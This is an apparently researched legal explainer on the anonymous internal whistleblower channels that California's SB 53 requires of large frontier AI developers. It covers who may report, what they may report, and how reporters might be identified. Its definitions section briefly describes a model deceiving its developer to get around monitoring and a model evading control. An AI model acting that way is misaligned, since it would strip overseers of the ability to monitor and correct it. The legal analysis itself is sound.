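# Anonymous internal reporting channels at large AI developers under California's SB 53

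## What SB 53 is and where the reporting channel fits

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two main parts. The first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Transparency Act), is in the Business and Professions Code and covers what AI developers must publish and report to the state. The second is in the Labor Code and concerns employees who report dangers. Section 1107.1(e), in this second part, requires the largest developers to run an internal channel through which certain employees can anonymously report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Transparency Act.

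The reporting channel is a small part of what SB 53 requires. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether their models could cause a catastrophe and what they do about that risk. Every developer in scope must publish a short report with each new model it deploys. It must also notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must send the same office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of their models. No developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The bill's Labor Code provisions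 bar developers from silencing or punishing employees who report, and add the channel.

### The definitions

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude) whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has. A company that has started a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations is covered before the run ends.

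A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controller with it, so a small laboratory inside a rich group counts as large. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million late in the bill's passage to meet opponents' objections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis of the near-final text.

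Catastrophic risk has the longest definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
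- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Legislature left out risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. Because the second item on the list requires "no meaningful human oversight", it does not cover a billion-dollar cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step, with a model as the tool.

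SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm that has already happened: loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and harm resulting from unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model behaves). The fourth does not require harm. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

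SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently in the Transparency Act and the Labor Code. Under the Transparency Act, the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while under the Labor Code, property damage or loss is enough. A theft that causes only property damage or loss is therefore a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules, but the company has no duty to report it to the state as one.

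The Labor Code uses the term "critical safety incident" to define who may use the channel. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Their reports must concern catastrophic risk, which is defined separately, or a breach of the Transparency Act. It is uncertain exactly which employees are covered. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes a broad reading that includes anyone with some responsibility for information security and a narrow reading that includes only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

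### The four parts of the channel, and the route outside

The channel has four parts, the first of which is the anonymous report. A large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can report anonymously if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Transparency Act. The Legislature did not define "reasonable".

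Each month, the company must tell the person who reported where its investigation stands and what it has done in response. It therefore needs a technical way to write back to a person whose name it does not have.

The third part requires the company to share the reports it received, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once each quarter. The company has no duty to share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

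The last part, the notice of rights, comes from a separate subdivision, 1107.1(d), and applies to all frontier developers, not only large ones. A developer can post the notice permanently in its workplaces, if new and remote staff receive an equivalent, or send each covered employee a written notice once a year and obtain an acknowledgement. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must therefore tell its covered employees that they may report dangers, but it need not offer them an anonymous channel.

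SB 53 also protects external reports, which go to a public authority rather than the company. Under section 1107.1(a), a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who takes a qualifying concern to the California Attorney General or a federal authority. The same protection applies inside the company when the employee reports to a manager with authority over them or to a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not require employees to report to the company first. They can also call the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs for all industries.

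The Attorney General may pass an external report on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a state agency. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly account, in anonymized and aggregated form, of the employee reports it has reviewed. Nobody outside the company is guaranteed to see an internal report. If one alerts the company to a critical safety incident, the company presumably then has 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services. But a catastrophic risk that has not yet turned into an incident does not trigger that deadline. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a company has no duty to tell that office of a specific and substantial danger as such. The internal channel seems most useful for this kind of warning, which can remain inside the company unless the employee also reports it externally.

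### Where the idea came from

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose equity they had already earned. The company quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymously, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was of little use to them because it protects reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

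"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter, asked AI companies to accept four principles. The second was a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 requires part of this. Developers must provide an anonymous channel, but they need not give employees a way to verify that it is anonymous. Reports go to the company, which informs its directors each quarter, and not to regulators or independent experts.

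In exchange, the signatories accepted that once an adequate process of this kind existed, employees should use it before making risk-related confidential information public. Until then, employees should stay free to go to the public. SB 53 gives employees a narrower process than the signatories proposed and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, no explicit protection for going public, even where danger is imminent.

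In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader California bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that would have required safety protocols and outside audits. He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a working group, which published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), in June 2025. The report cites the open letter and makes a similar point that a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not violate any statute. It suggests that policymakers consider protecting a wider range of whistleblower reports, perhaps using a good-faith standard borrowed from cybersecurity. It notes that these reports may go to a board or government body through secure and "potentially anonymous" means, but does not recommend that every large developer have such a channel.

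The reporting channel predates the final report, so it cannot have originated there. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill as it stood on 27 March 2025, describes a much shorter measure, with whistleblower rules and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. That version already included the anonymous process, the monthly update and the quarterly report, and it let any employee use the process. The Legislature later added the framework and incident-reporting duties, and by the time Newsom signed the bill it had limited the process to covered employees of large developers.

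The groups sponsoring the bill told the committee that engineers are likely to be the first to know of a danger but may fear dismissal if they report it to a supervisor. They argued that an anonymous channel would alert the company without the government having to step in. They also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the bill would codify an emerging norm. This is an advocate's claim, and it does not establish that those processes were anonymous or provided updates to the people who reported. If the claim is right, section 1107.1(e) mainly sets a minimum for those companies and stops them from abandoning their processes later.

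The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry as unnecessary. They argued that existing law draws a clear line by tying protection to illegal acts, whereas researchers working on new technology may honestly disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". That phrase is vague, but the sponsors answered that a nearly unregulated industry can do dangerous things without breaking any law, and the Legislature accepted their argument.

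### Which companies must run one

The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and that OpenAI was the only large one. By that count, only OpenAI had to run the channel.

Anthropic, however, seems to consider itself a large frontier developer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, which it did on 19 December 2025. Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Compliance Framework would "serve as our compliance framework for SB 53", and referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves". Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. A company could publish one voluntarily, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but presenting the document as compliance with SB 53 is a strong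 sign that Anthropic thinks the duty applies to it.

The two sources most likely differ because they rest on different evidence. The Institute counted developers *publicly known* to have passed 10^26 operations. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, while Anthropic knows its own figure. The Legislature recognized this difficulty and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which developers the definitions cover.

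The Institute's classification of xAI as a smaller developer also looks doubtful. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward a developer's total, and Musk also controls SpaceX, which takes in billions of dollars a year. On a plain reading of the affiliate clause, xAI is a large developer too.

So the January count is too low. As of October 2026, a reasonable working list of companies that must run the channel is OpenAI, Anthropic and, very probably, xAI. Google, Meta and Microsoft meet the revenue threshold, so their status depends on whether they have begun a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. The Institute did not treat that as publicly known in January, and any of them may well have begun one since. SB 53 does not provide for a public register, so if a company has declared nothing, the staff who know how much compute its models used are best placed to tell whether it must run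 a channel.

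## Who may use the channel, what they may report, and how they are told

At a company that must run the channel, covered employees may use it under section 1107.1(e)(1) if they believe in good faith that they have information about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Transparency Act. Three hypothetical workers illustrate the scope of this rule. A biosecurity evaluator tests whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. A product engineer builds features for the company's chatbot. A contracted tester from an outside firm tries to bypass the model's safeguards.

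### Covered employees

The biosecurity evaluator qualifies on any reading of the definition, since mass harm from a pathogen the model helped make would be a critical safety incident. The definition refers to the risk of an incident, so none has to have occurred.

Whether the product engineer is covered depends on his duties. The broad reading that the Institute for Law & AI describes would include him if he had any responsibility for information security. An engineer who maintains access controls on the servers that hold the model weights might therefore qualify, while one who designs the chat window probably would not. The Institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are likely covered, but that a court may have to decide.

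Suppose an engineer adding voice input discovers that spoken requests bypass the filter that blocks questions about pathogens. A safety evaluator may not know this. But finding a danger does not make the engineer responsible for managing it, so he is probably not a covered employee with a right to use the anonymous channel. If his manager then assigns him to fix the filter, he arguably becomes one, but by then the manager already knows about the problem.

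The contracted tester who does safety work all day still falls outside the definition because she is not the developer's employee. Frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations, according to the Institute, which suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are really employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* also points to California's expansive definitions of "employee" and its joint-employer rules, under which two companies can both be responsible for one worker. It advises AI developers to make sure their contractors and service providers adopt compliant practices. But a tester who had to sue to establish her status would lose the anonymity the channel is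 supposed to offer.

Former employees also seem to be excluded from the channel, since they are no longer responsible for any of the company's risks. The 2024 open letter, however, had asked for a process that included them.

### What they may report

The evaluator can report a catastrophic danger even from a fairly small model, because the Labor Code defines catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, while the Transparency Act refers to frontier models. But the threshold for harm is high. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Institute gives the example of a model that could kill hundreds of people in unconnected ways over a long period. That danger might not be reportable, because no single incident would account for the deaths.

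The exclusion of lawful federal activity has also drawn criticism. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, an article for the online magazine Tech Policy Press, Luskin (2025) objects that such activity can still be deadly, and cites the atomic tests in Nevada. The objection matters in practice because AI developers supply the US military. If an agency's lawful use of a model created the danger, a developer's employee could not report it as a catastrophic risk.

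The evaluator needs an honest belief that her information indicates a danger of this size, but she does not have to prove it or calculate a death toll. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft of the bill, therefore overstated the requirement when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a safety problem would cause. The definition may still discourage people, as the Institute also worries. An employee who sees something alarming but cannot say whether it would harm 5 people or 5,000 may decide that it does not qualify.

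SB 53 can protect covered employees who report before harm has occurred. They may report a danger from a catastrophic risk, which is by definition "foreseeable" and so can lie in the future, or a violation of the Transparency Act, which need not have hurt anyone. The San Francisco Public Press also reported that, outside one catastrophic scenario, employees are protected only after harm has occurred. That misreading rests on the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report. Senator Wiener, whom the outlet portrayed as unfamiliar with his own bill, had correctly told it that the protection would apply "before or after" harm.

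Covered employees are responsible for a wider range of risks than they may report as dangers. For example, a security engineer may qualify as a covered employee because she guards against the theft of model weights, but a theft that she thinks would cause $20 million in losses is far too small a risk to be catastrophic.

She may still be able to report it as a violation of the Transparency Act. A large developer must have and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights, tests for dangerous capabilities and risks from internal use. If the company has skipped a security measure it committed to in its framework, it has broken the law, however small the likely loss. The evaluator could also report that the company released a model without a biosecurity test the framework required, or that it made a materially false public statement about the results.

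The range of reportable violations depends partly on how the company writes its framework, because employees can check conduct against specific commitments, while a vague framework is harder to violate. The channel covers reports that the developer "violated" the Transparency Act, in the past tense, so a plan to skip a test next month may not qualify unless the plan itself creates a catastrophic danger.

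### Good faith and reasonable cause

The standard of belief for using the channel is lower than the standard for protection against retaliation. To use the channel, a covered employee needs only good faith, which ordinarily means an honest belief. To claim retaliation under section 1107.1(a), the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger or a violation, so the belief must also have a sensible basis. Subdivision (e), which creates the channel, does not itself ban retaliation. As the Institute points out, an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause has used the channel properly, but has no claim under subdivision (a) if the company identifies and punishes them.

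Suppose the evaluator sees the model give an unusually good answer to a question about a pathogen and reports it anonymously. The investigators find that the answer closely follows a public textbook, and the Legislature excluded risks from information that is already available in similar form. Her belief was honest, but whether it was reasonable might depend on how easily she could have found the textbook. If her manager identifies her and removes her from the project, the company can argue that subdivision (a) did not protect her.

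The gap is probably small for a well-documented report, because reasonable cause does not require the employee to be right. The Institute describes "reasonable cause" as friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law, while Luskin complains that SB 53 demands more than a good-faith belief and so departs from standard whistleblower law. The Institute's argument is stronger, since the general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, uses the same phrase. Industry opponents of the bill also argued that researchers may honestly disagree about which dangers are specific and substantial. If they do, the disagreement should help an employee, because a belief that competent colleagues share is hard to call unreasonable.

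The mismatch between the standards for reporting and for protection matters most for early and ambiguous warnings, such as a single strange test result. An anonymous channel should be good at collecting these, and the lower standard for reporting encourages employees to submit them. But an employee who learns that protection from retaliation requires more than good faith may wait for better evidence.

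Company policies could close the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains companies' own answers to a questionnaire from that AI safety nonprofit. Four of five developers said their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, and the fifth declined to answer. The question treated the two standards as alternatives, so a "yes" does not show that a company protects an employee who meets only the lower one.

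### Who receives the report

Subdivision (a) may also fail to protect an employee because of who receives the report. Inside the company, it covers only reports to someone with authority over the employee or to "another covered employee" who can investigate or correct the problem. The evaluator's manager qualifies, as does a senior safety team member who can order an investigation. But companies often send whistleblower reports elsewhere. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that employees could report to a board member or committee, the chief compliance or risk officer, the legal department, human resources or an independent third party.

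A compliance officer usually has no authority over the evaluator, so the question is whether the officer is a covered employee. An officer whose job includes investigating reports of catastrophic risk has a good claim to be "addressing" that risk. A lawyer or human resources manager who handles every kind of complaint has a weaker claim. This could matter at OpenAI, whose channels run through its legal team, according to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* in Transformer, a publication about AI. The article raises a different problem, that the same lawyers would have to defend the company. An outside vendor that operates a hotline is not an employee.

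Section 1102.5 fills part of the gap. As Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) reproduces it, the section covers reports to "another employee" who has authority to investigate, discover or correct a violation, with no requirement that the recipient be a covered employee. But it protects only reports of legal violations. For a covered employee with reasonable cause, the two sections combine as follows:

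| Who receives the report | Violation of the Transparency Act | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's manager | Both sections protect the report | 1107.1(a) protects it |
| A covered colleague who can investigate | Both sections protect the report | 1107.1(a) protects it |
| A compliance officer who can investigate but is not a covered employee | 1102.5 protects it | Neither section clearly protects it |
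| An outside vendor | Neither section names vendors | Neither section names vendors |

A court would probably be more generous to the reporter than the bottom rows suggest. Section 1107.1(e) describes the report as going "to the large frontier developer", so a vendor can be seen as merely delivering the report to its real recipients, the people who open it. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, according to the full text of SB 53 in the legislation database AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It would be odd for the Legislature to order companies to build a channel and leave employees unprotected for using it. Still, an employee would have to win this argument. A company could remove the doubt by making a covered employee with authority to investigate the formal recipient of every report.

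Section 1102.5 also protects the product engineer, because it covers all employees. If he reasonably believes that the broken filter violates the company's framework, the company may not retaliate against him for reporting this to his manager or to anyone with authority to investigate. The Institute reasons that he should have the same protection if he reports a violation through the anonymous channel, though it is unclear whether companies will let him use it. If the filter breaks no law, neither section protects him. Luskin notes that he may have another remedy under California common law, which lets employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Section 1102.5 does not protect the contracted tester, because she is not an employee.

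A report does not lose protection because the company already knows about the problem. Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Broadens Whistleblower Protections* (2023) summarizes *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, in which the court unanimously held that section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation their employer already knows about. The case did not concern SB 53, but section 1107.1(a) also protects "disclosing" information, and a court would have little reason to read the word differently there. Three evaluators who saw the same skipped test could therefore all report it.

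### How employees learn of their rights

Few of these distinctions will be obvious to the people they affect, so the notice of rights should explain them. Section 1107.1(d), as FindLaw reproduces it, lets a developer choose between a permanent workplace notice and a yearly written one that each covered employee acknowledges. A developer that posts a workplace notice must also give an equivalent notice to new covered employees, and to remote ones "periodically". The Legislature did not define "periodically", or employees' "responsibilities", which the notice must cover along with their rights. At a large developer, the notice should presumably mention the anonymous channel and the monthly updates, since both are rights under the same section.

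The law requires notice only to covered employees, and either a posted notice or an annual written notice is enough. Some summaries overstate this duty. Greenberg Traurig's tells employers to notify "all employees" and lists both methods as though the law required both. A cautious employer might choose to do all of that.

Each method has a weakness. A poster shows only that the information was displayed. An annual notice creates a record for each person, but subdivision (d) does not expressly require the company to send one when somebody joins. An evaluator who starts in February, just after the annual notice goes out, might not hear about the channel for eleven months, unless the general duty of "clear notice" requires the company to act sooner.

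Under the written method, the company must also decide who is covered before it can notify them. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a compliance checklist for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to identify covered employees, send them the notices and track compliance for existing and new staff. But who counts as covered is disputed, and the company has an interest in where the line is drawn. If its list is too short, some eligible people will not be notified and may conclude that they have no rights, although a company's list cannot change the legal definition.

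The simplest solution is for a company to send all staff the same notice, quoting the definition and explaining that section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. The product engineer would then know that he could report the broken filter to someone, and the company would not need to decide in advance whether he is covered. This would take one extra email, so it is hard to see a good reason not to do it.

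### What AI company staff know about reporting

The evidence on awareness is thin, and none of it measures the effect of SB 53's notices. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. Its campaign page *AI Companies* reports that "a large share" of them did not know of or did not understand their company's internal system. This shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the page does not give the share, the number of people interviewed, or how AIWI found them. People unhappy with their company's policies may also have been more willing to talk to AIWI, which was campaigning for companies to publish them.

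In comments AIWI published, one insider reported not being well informed about the procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected a formal report to bring subtle consequences rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when an employee had taken part in training on whistleblowing. Employees with these concerns can read a poster without anyone recording their interest, which is an advantage over training or a request to human resources. Neither form of notice will do much for employees who know about the channel and think it is a trap, a suspicion AIWI also found.

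A larger survey may give better numbers. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A five-minute core questionnaire and an optional ten-minute extension cover concerns, barriers to speaking up and ways to report. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI plans to use its recruitment routes, questions only insiders could answer, and a search for inconsistent responses to check that respondents work at these companies. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so the results may not show how awareness differs between companies. AIWI promises a report, but no results appear to be public as of October 2026.

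The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it assessed a zero for whistleblowing training. To score well, a company needed regular training for all employees and specialized training for managers and investigators. Some companies may train staff without publishing anything about it, so a zero is weak evidence that a company offers no training. But the scores suggest that, shortly before SB 53 took effect, outsiders had little reason to assume that employees knew their reporting options.

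### Whether too few people qualify

The strictest limits on eligibility came late in the bill's drafting. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts let contractors, board members, corporate officers and all employees qualify as whistleblowers, but amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed the group to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved.

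Critics think SB 53's coverage leaves out many of the people most likely to notice a problem. Luskin lists contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address critical safety incidents. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning". The San Francisco Public Press found that whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees. California's law on unsafe patient care also protects patients. In the report that Newsom commissioned, Bommasani and colleagues had identified coverage of contractors as a central question for AI policy.

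The main argument for the narrower rule is that the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are best placed to judge them. The Institute lists this as an advantage of SB 53 because it should lead to better-informed reports. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the San Francisco Public Press a different reason. AI companies feared that insiders would expose trade secrets or drag them into disputes, and Gandhi accepted that protecting more people might lead to more unfair use of the law. He described the final text as an attempt at balance.

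Gandhi's reason makes some sense for external reports and lawsuits, but much less for the internal channel. A report that stays inside the company does not expose its trade secrets to outsiders, and using the channel does not by itself give anyone the right to sue. The Legislature could have opened the channel to every employee and kept the protection against retaliation narrow, but it applied the same definition to both.

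The argument from expertise is stronger, but it supports listening carefully to specialists more than it supports excluding everyone else. The evaluator is better than the product engineer at judging how dangerous an answer about a pathogen is, but the engineer may be the only person who knows that the filter is broken, and the company's investigators can ask the evaluator what that means. The research on past whistleblowers is only loosely relevant. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that over 90% of the whistleblowers it studied were insiders, and roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. This supports a focus on people with inside access, but seniority is not the same as responsibility for safety, and an experienced product engineer could be a mid-level employee too.

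The critics seem right that too few people may use the channel, though some of them misdescribe what covered employees may report. A company can fix much of this by letting all staff use its channel, and the policy that OpenAI (2026) published in January refers to employees in general. But a company can change a voluntary policy. Congress is considering the broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it remains pending. If it passes in that form, the contracted tester would gain federal protection against retaliation but would still have no right under SB 53 to use the anonymous channel.

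## How an anonymous report is made, and what can reveal its author

SB 53 does not prescribe a technology for the internal channel. A locked letterbox could receive anonymous reports but could not send the monthly updates back to the reporter. Commercial hotlines have offered two-way messaging for years. Suppose the biosecurity evaluator's company has hired a hotline vendor to run its channel, and she learns that the company released a model without a test its framework required.

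### From the first report to the reply

The evaluator can report through a web form or by telephone. Web forms now account for 71% of reports at the hotline vendor Safecall (2026). On a typical form, she describes what happened, says who was involved and can attach files. If she calls, an operator usually asks for similar information and types in her answers.

When an employee submits a report, the system gives her a random number and asks her to choose a password. The number and password take the place of her name. The Association for Information Systems' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes this procedure for EthicsPoint, a hotline service that several universities also use, where the number is called a report key. She needs the key to check on her case, so Georgia Tech's *Taking a Closer Look at EthicsPoint* (2018) tells users to keep it. If she loses it, the vendor presumably has no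 address to send a new one to, and she would have to file a second report.

The company's investigators can then post questions in the file. She logs in with her key and password to answer them or add evidence, so investigators can interview her without knowing her name, over weeks if necessary. If she never logs in again, they have only what she wrote the first time. George Washington University's *Reporting and EthicsPoint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* advises reporters to return regularly in case there are questions or updates.

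The company decides which employees can open the file. Georgia Tech's system blocks any review team member whom the reporter lists as a participant or manager from opening it, and another investigator takes the case. This works only if the reporter knows whom to list. If the evaluator knows that a test was missing but not who dropped it, whoever dropped it could be on the review team and read her report.

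The vendor's records are less dangerous than they might seem. According to EthicsPoint's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the service keeps no connection logs containing IP addresses (the numbers that identify a device or network on the internet), and its contract bars it from trying to identify reporters. These are the vendor's own assurances, but a vendor that exposed reporters would soon lose customers.

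A company that monitors its laptops and network may have a record of when an employee opened the hotline's website, even if the vendor deletes its own records. EthicsPoint suggests that anyone uneasy about using a work computer use one elsewhere. It adds that fewer than 12% of reports come in during business hours, so many reporters may already be doing this.

### Anonymous and confidential

A report is anonymous if nobody who handles it knows who wrote it, and confidential if somebody knows but has agreed to keep the name from others. Ethicontrol, another hotline vendor, says in its *Whistleblowing FAQ* that a report is anonymous only if neither the vendor's staff nor the company's response team knows the reporter's identity. Ethicontrol also lets people report confidentially or identify themselves to the response team.

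SB 53 requires a process through which employees can report "anonymously", so an email address that only one trusted lawyer reads would not be enough, because the lawyer would see the sender's name. A company could satisfy the law by offering both an anonymous channel and a confidential one like this. Some employees might prefer the confidential channel, since an investigator who knows who they are can speak to them directly.

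Confidentiality fails if the person who knows the reporter's name reveals it, but an anonymous reporter can be identified without anyone breaking a promise, because a reader may work out who wrote the report.

### What the hotline cannot hide

Suppose 300 employees may use the channel, and the evaluator's report describes an evaluation result that only 6 people saw. The number of possible authors falls from 300 to 6 before anyone looks at a log, so a random guess has a 1 in 6 chance of naming her.

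Now suppose the hotline works as intended, but she had raised the matter with her manager two weeks earlier, and none of the other five had. If the manager considers her ten times as likely as each of the others to have written the report, the chance that it was her is 10 in 15, or about 67%, which leaves her very little anonymity. Even if he considers her only three times as likely, the chance is 3 in 8, more than double the 1 in 6 of a random guess.

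Access records can further reduce the number of possible authors. If her report quotes a figure that appears only in the second draft of a memo, and the document system shows that three of the six opened that draft, three candidates remain. AI developers have good reason to keep detailed access records, because they need to protect their models from theft, but these records also make it easier to identify an employee who reports.

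Attached files can also identify the reporter. A document's properties may include its author's or editor's name, and Georgia Tech warns users to remove personal information from files before uploading them. A file that only one person downloaded can identify her even if she has removed every name from it.

Her writing may also identify her. A colleague might recognize a favorite phrase, and software can compare the report with emails and chat messages. This is much easier with 6 possible authors than with 300. She could ask a language model to rewrite the text, but if she used her employer's own model through her work account, her draft might end up in the company's logs. Each answer she posts in the message box gives investigators more of her writing and may reveal more about what she knows.

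The Institute for Law & AI concludes that companies can probably identify anonymous reporters, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel, which shrinks the pool of possible authors. Opening the channel to 3,000 people would not help the evaluator much, because only six people saw the result. It would help someone reporting a fact that many employees know, such as a false public statement about the company's testing.

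An employee can protect herself by leaving out details, but the law refers to a "specific and substantial danger", and a vague report gives investigators little to check. She might do better to tell them which records to examine, so that they find the result themselves, and leave out anything that only she could have known. The company can also protect her by giving the investigation to people outside her team and removing identifying details before anyone else reads the report.

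### What SB 53 leaves open

SB 53 does not require a company to take any of these precautions, and it does not define "reasonable." As the Institute points out, it also sets no confidentiality policy for the channel and does not explicitly bar companies from seeking a reporter's identity. If an investigator works out that the evaluator wrote the report, nothing in section 1107.1(e) expressly stops him from telling her manager. By contrast, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 federal law that requires listed companies to take complaints about their accounts, calls for a channel that is confidential and anonymous.

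The text of SB 53 in AGORA bars the Attorney General from including anything in the yearly account of employee reports that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, and it exempts those reports from California's public records law. Companies have no matching duty, although they are more likely than the state to know who the six people are.

The evaluator can still reasonably argue that the company is not allowed to try to identify her. A process that routinely traced its users would not really be anonymous, and courts must construe the act liberally. The company could answer that "anonymously" describes how an employee submits a report, and that the Legislature could easily have banned tracing if it had wanted to.

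A court might treat an investigation of the missing test differently from a search for the reporter. To learn why nobody ran the test, investigators may have to find out who knew it hadn't been run, and they may recognize the author as they do so. A rule against learning the author's identity could make the investigation impossible. That justification doesn't apply when a company sets out to find the author, as the chief executive of Barclays did in 2016. The word "anonymously" in SB 53 gives a court some basis for forbidding such a search, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

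The ban on retaliation in section 1107.1(a) fills part of the gap. It bars policies that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, as well as retaliation against those who make them. A policy of tracing every anonymous report might count as preventing disclosure, though "prevents" is a strong word for a policy that only discourages it. The ban is less likely to cover a single search for a reporter's name, because learning an employee's name does not by itself change her pay, duties or prospects.

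Revealing a whistleblower's name to others may count as retaliation. In *Halliburton v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that an employer had retaliated against a whistleblower by disclosing his identity to his colleagues. That case arose under Sarbanes-Oxley, so a California court interpreting SB 53 would not have to follow it. It also concerned exposing a whistleblower, which is more serious than privately working out who he is.

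If the company identifies the evaluator and then demotes her, SB 53 requires her to show only that her report was probably a contributing factor in the demotion. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have demoted her anyway for legitimate reasons. The first step is difficult because her manager can claim he didn't know who wrote the report, and her anonymity makes it harder to prove that he did.

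Evidence that the company searched for the reporter would help her answer that claim. A company that searches and later disciplines one of the six people therefore takes a legal risk, even if the search was lawful. That risk may be SB 53's strongest deterrent to trying to identify a reporter.

She can also ask a court to order the company to stop the retaliation while her case proceeds, and the court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. But suing would normally reveal her identity to the company. The ban therefore gives her a remedy for retaliation after the company identifies her, but any promise not to try to identify her has to come from the company's own policy.

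### Whether anonymity brings more reports

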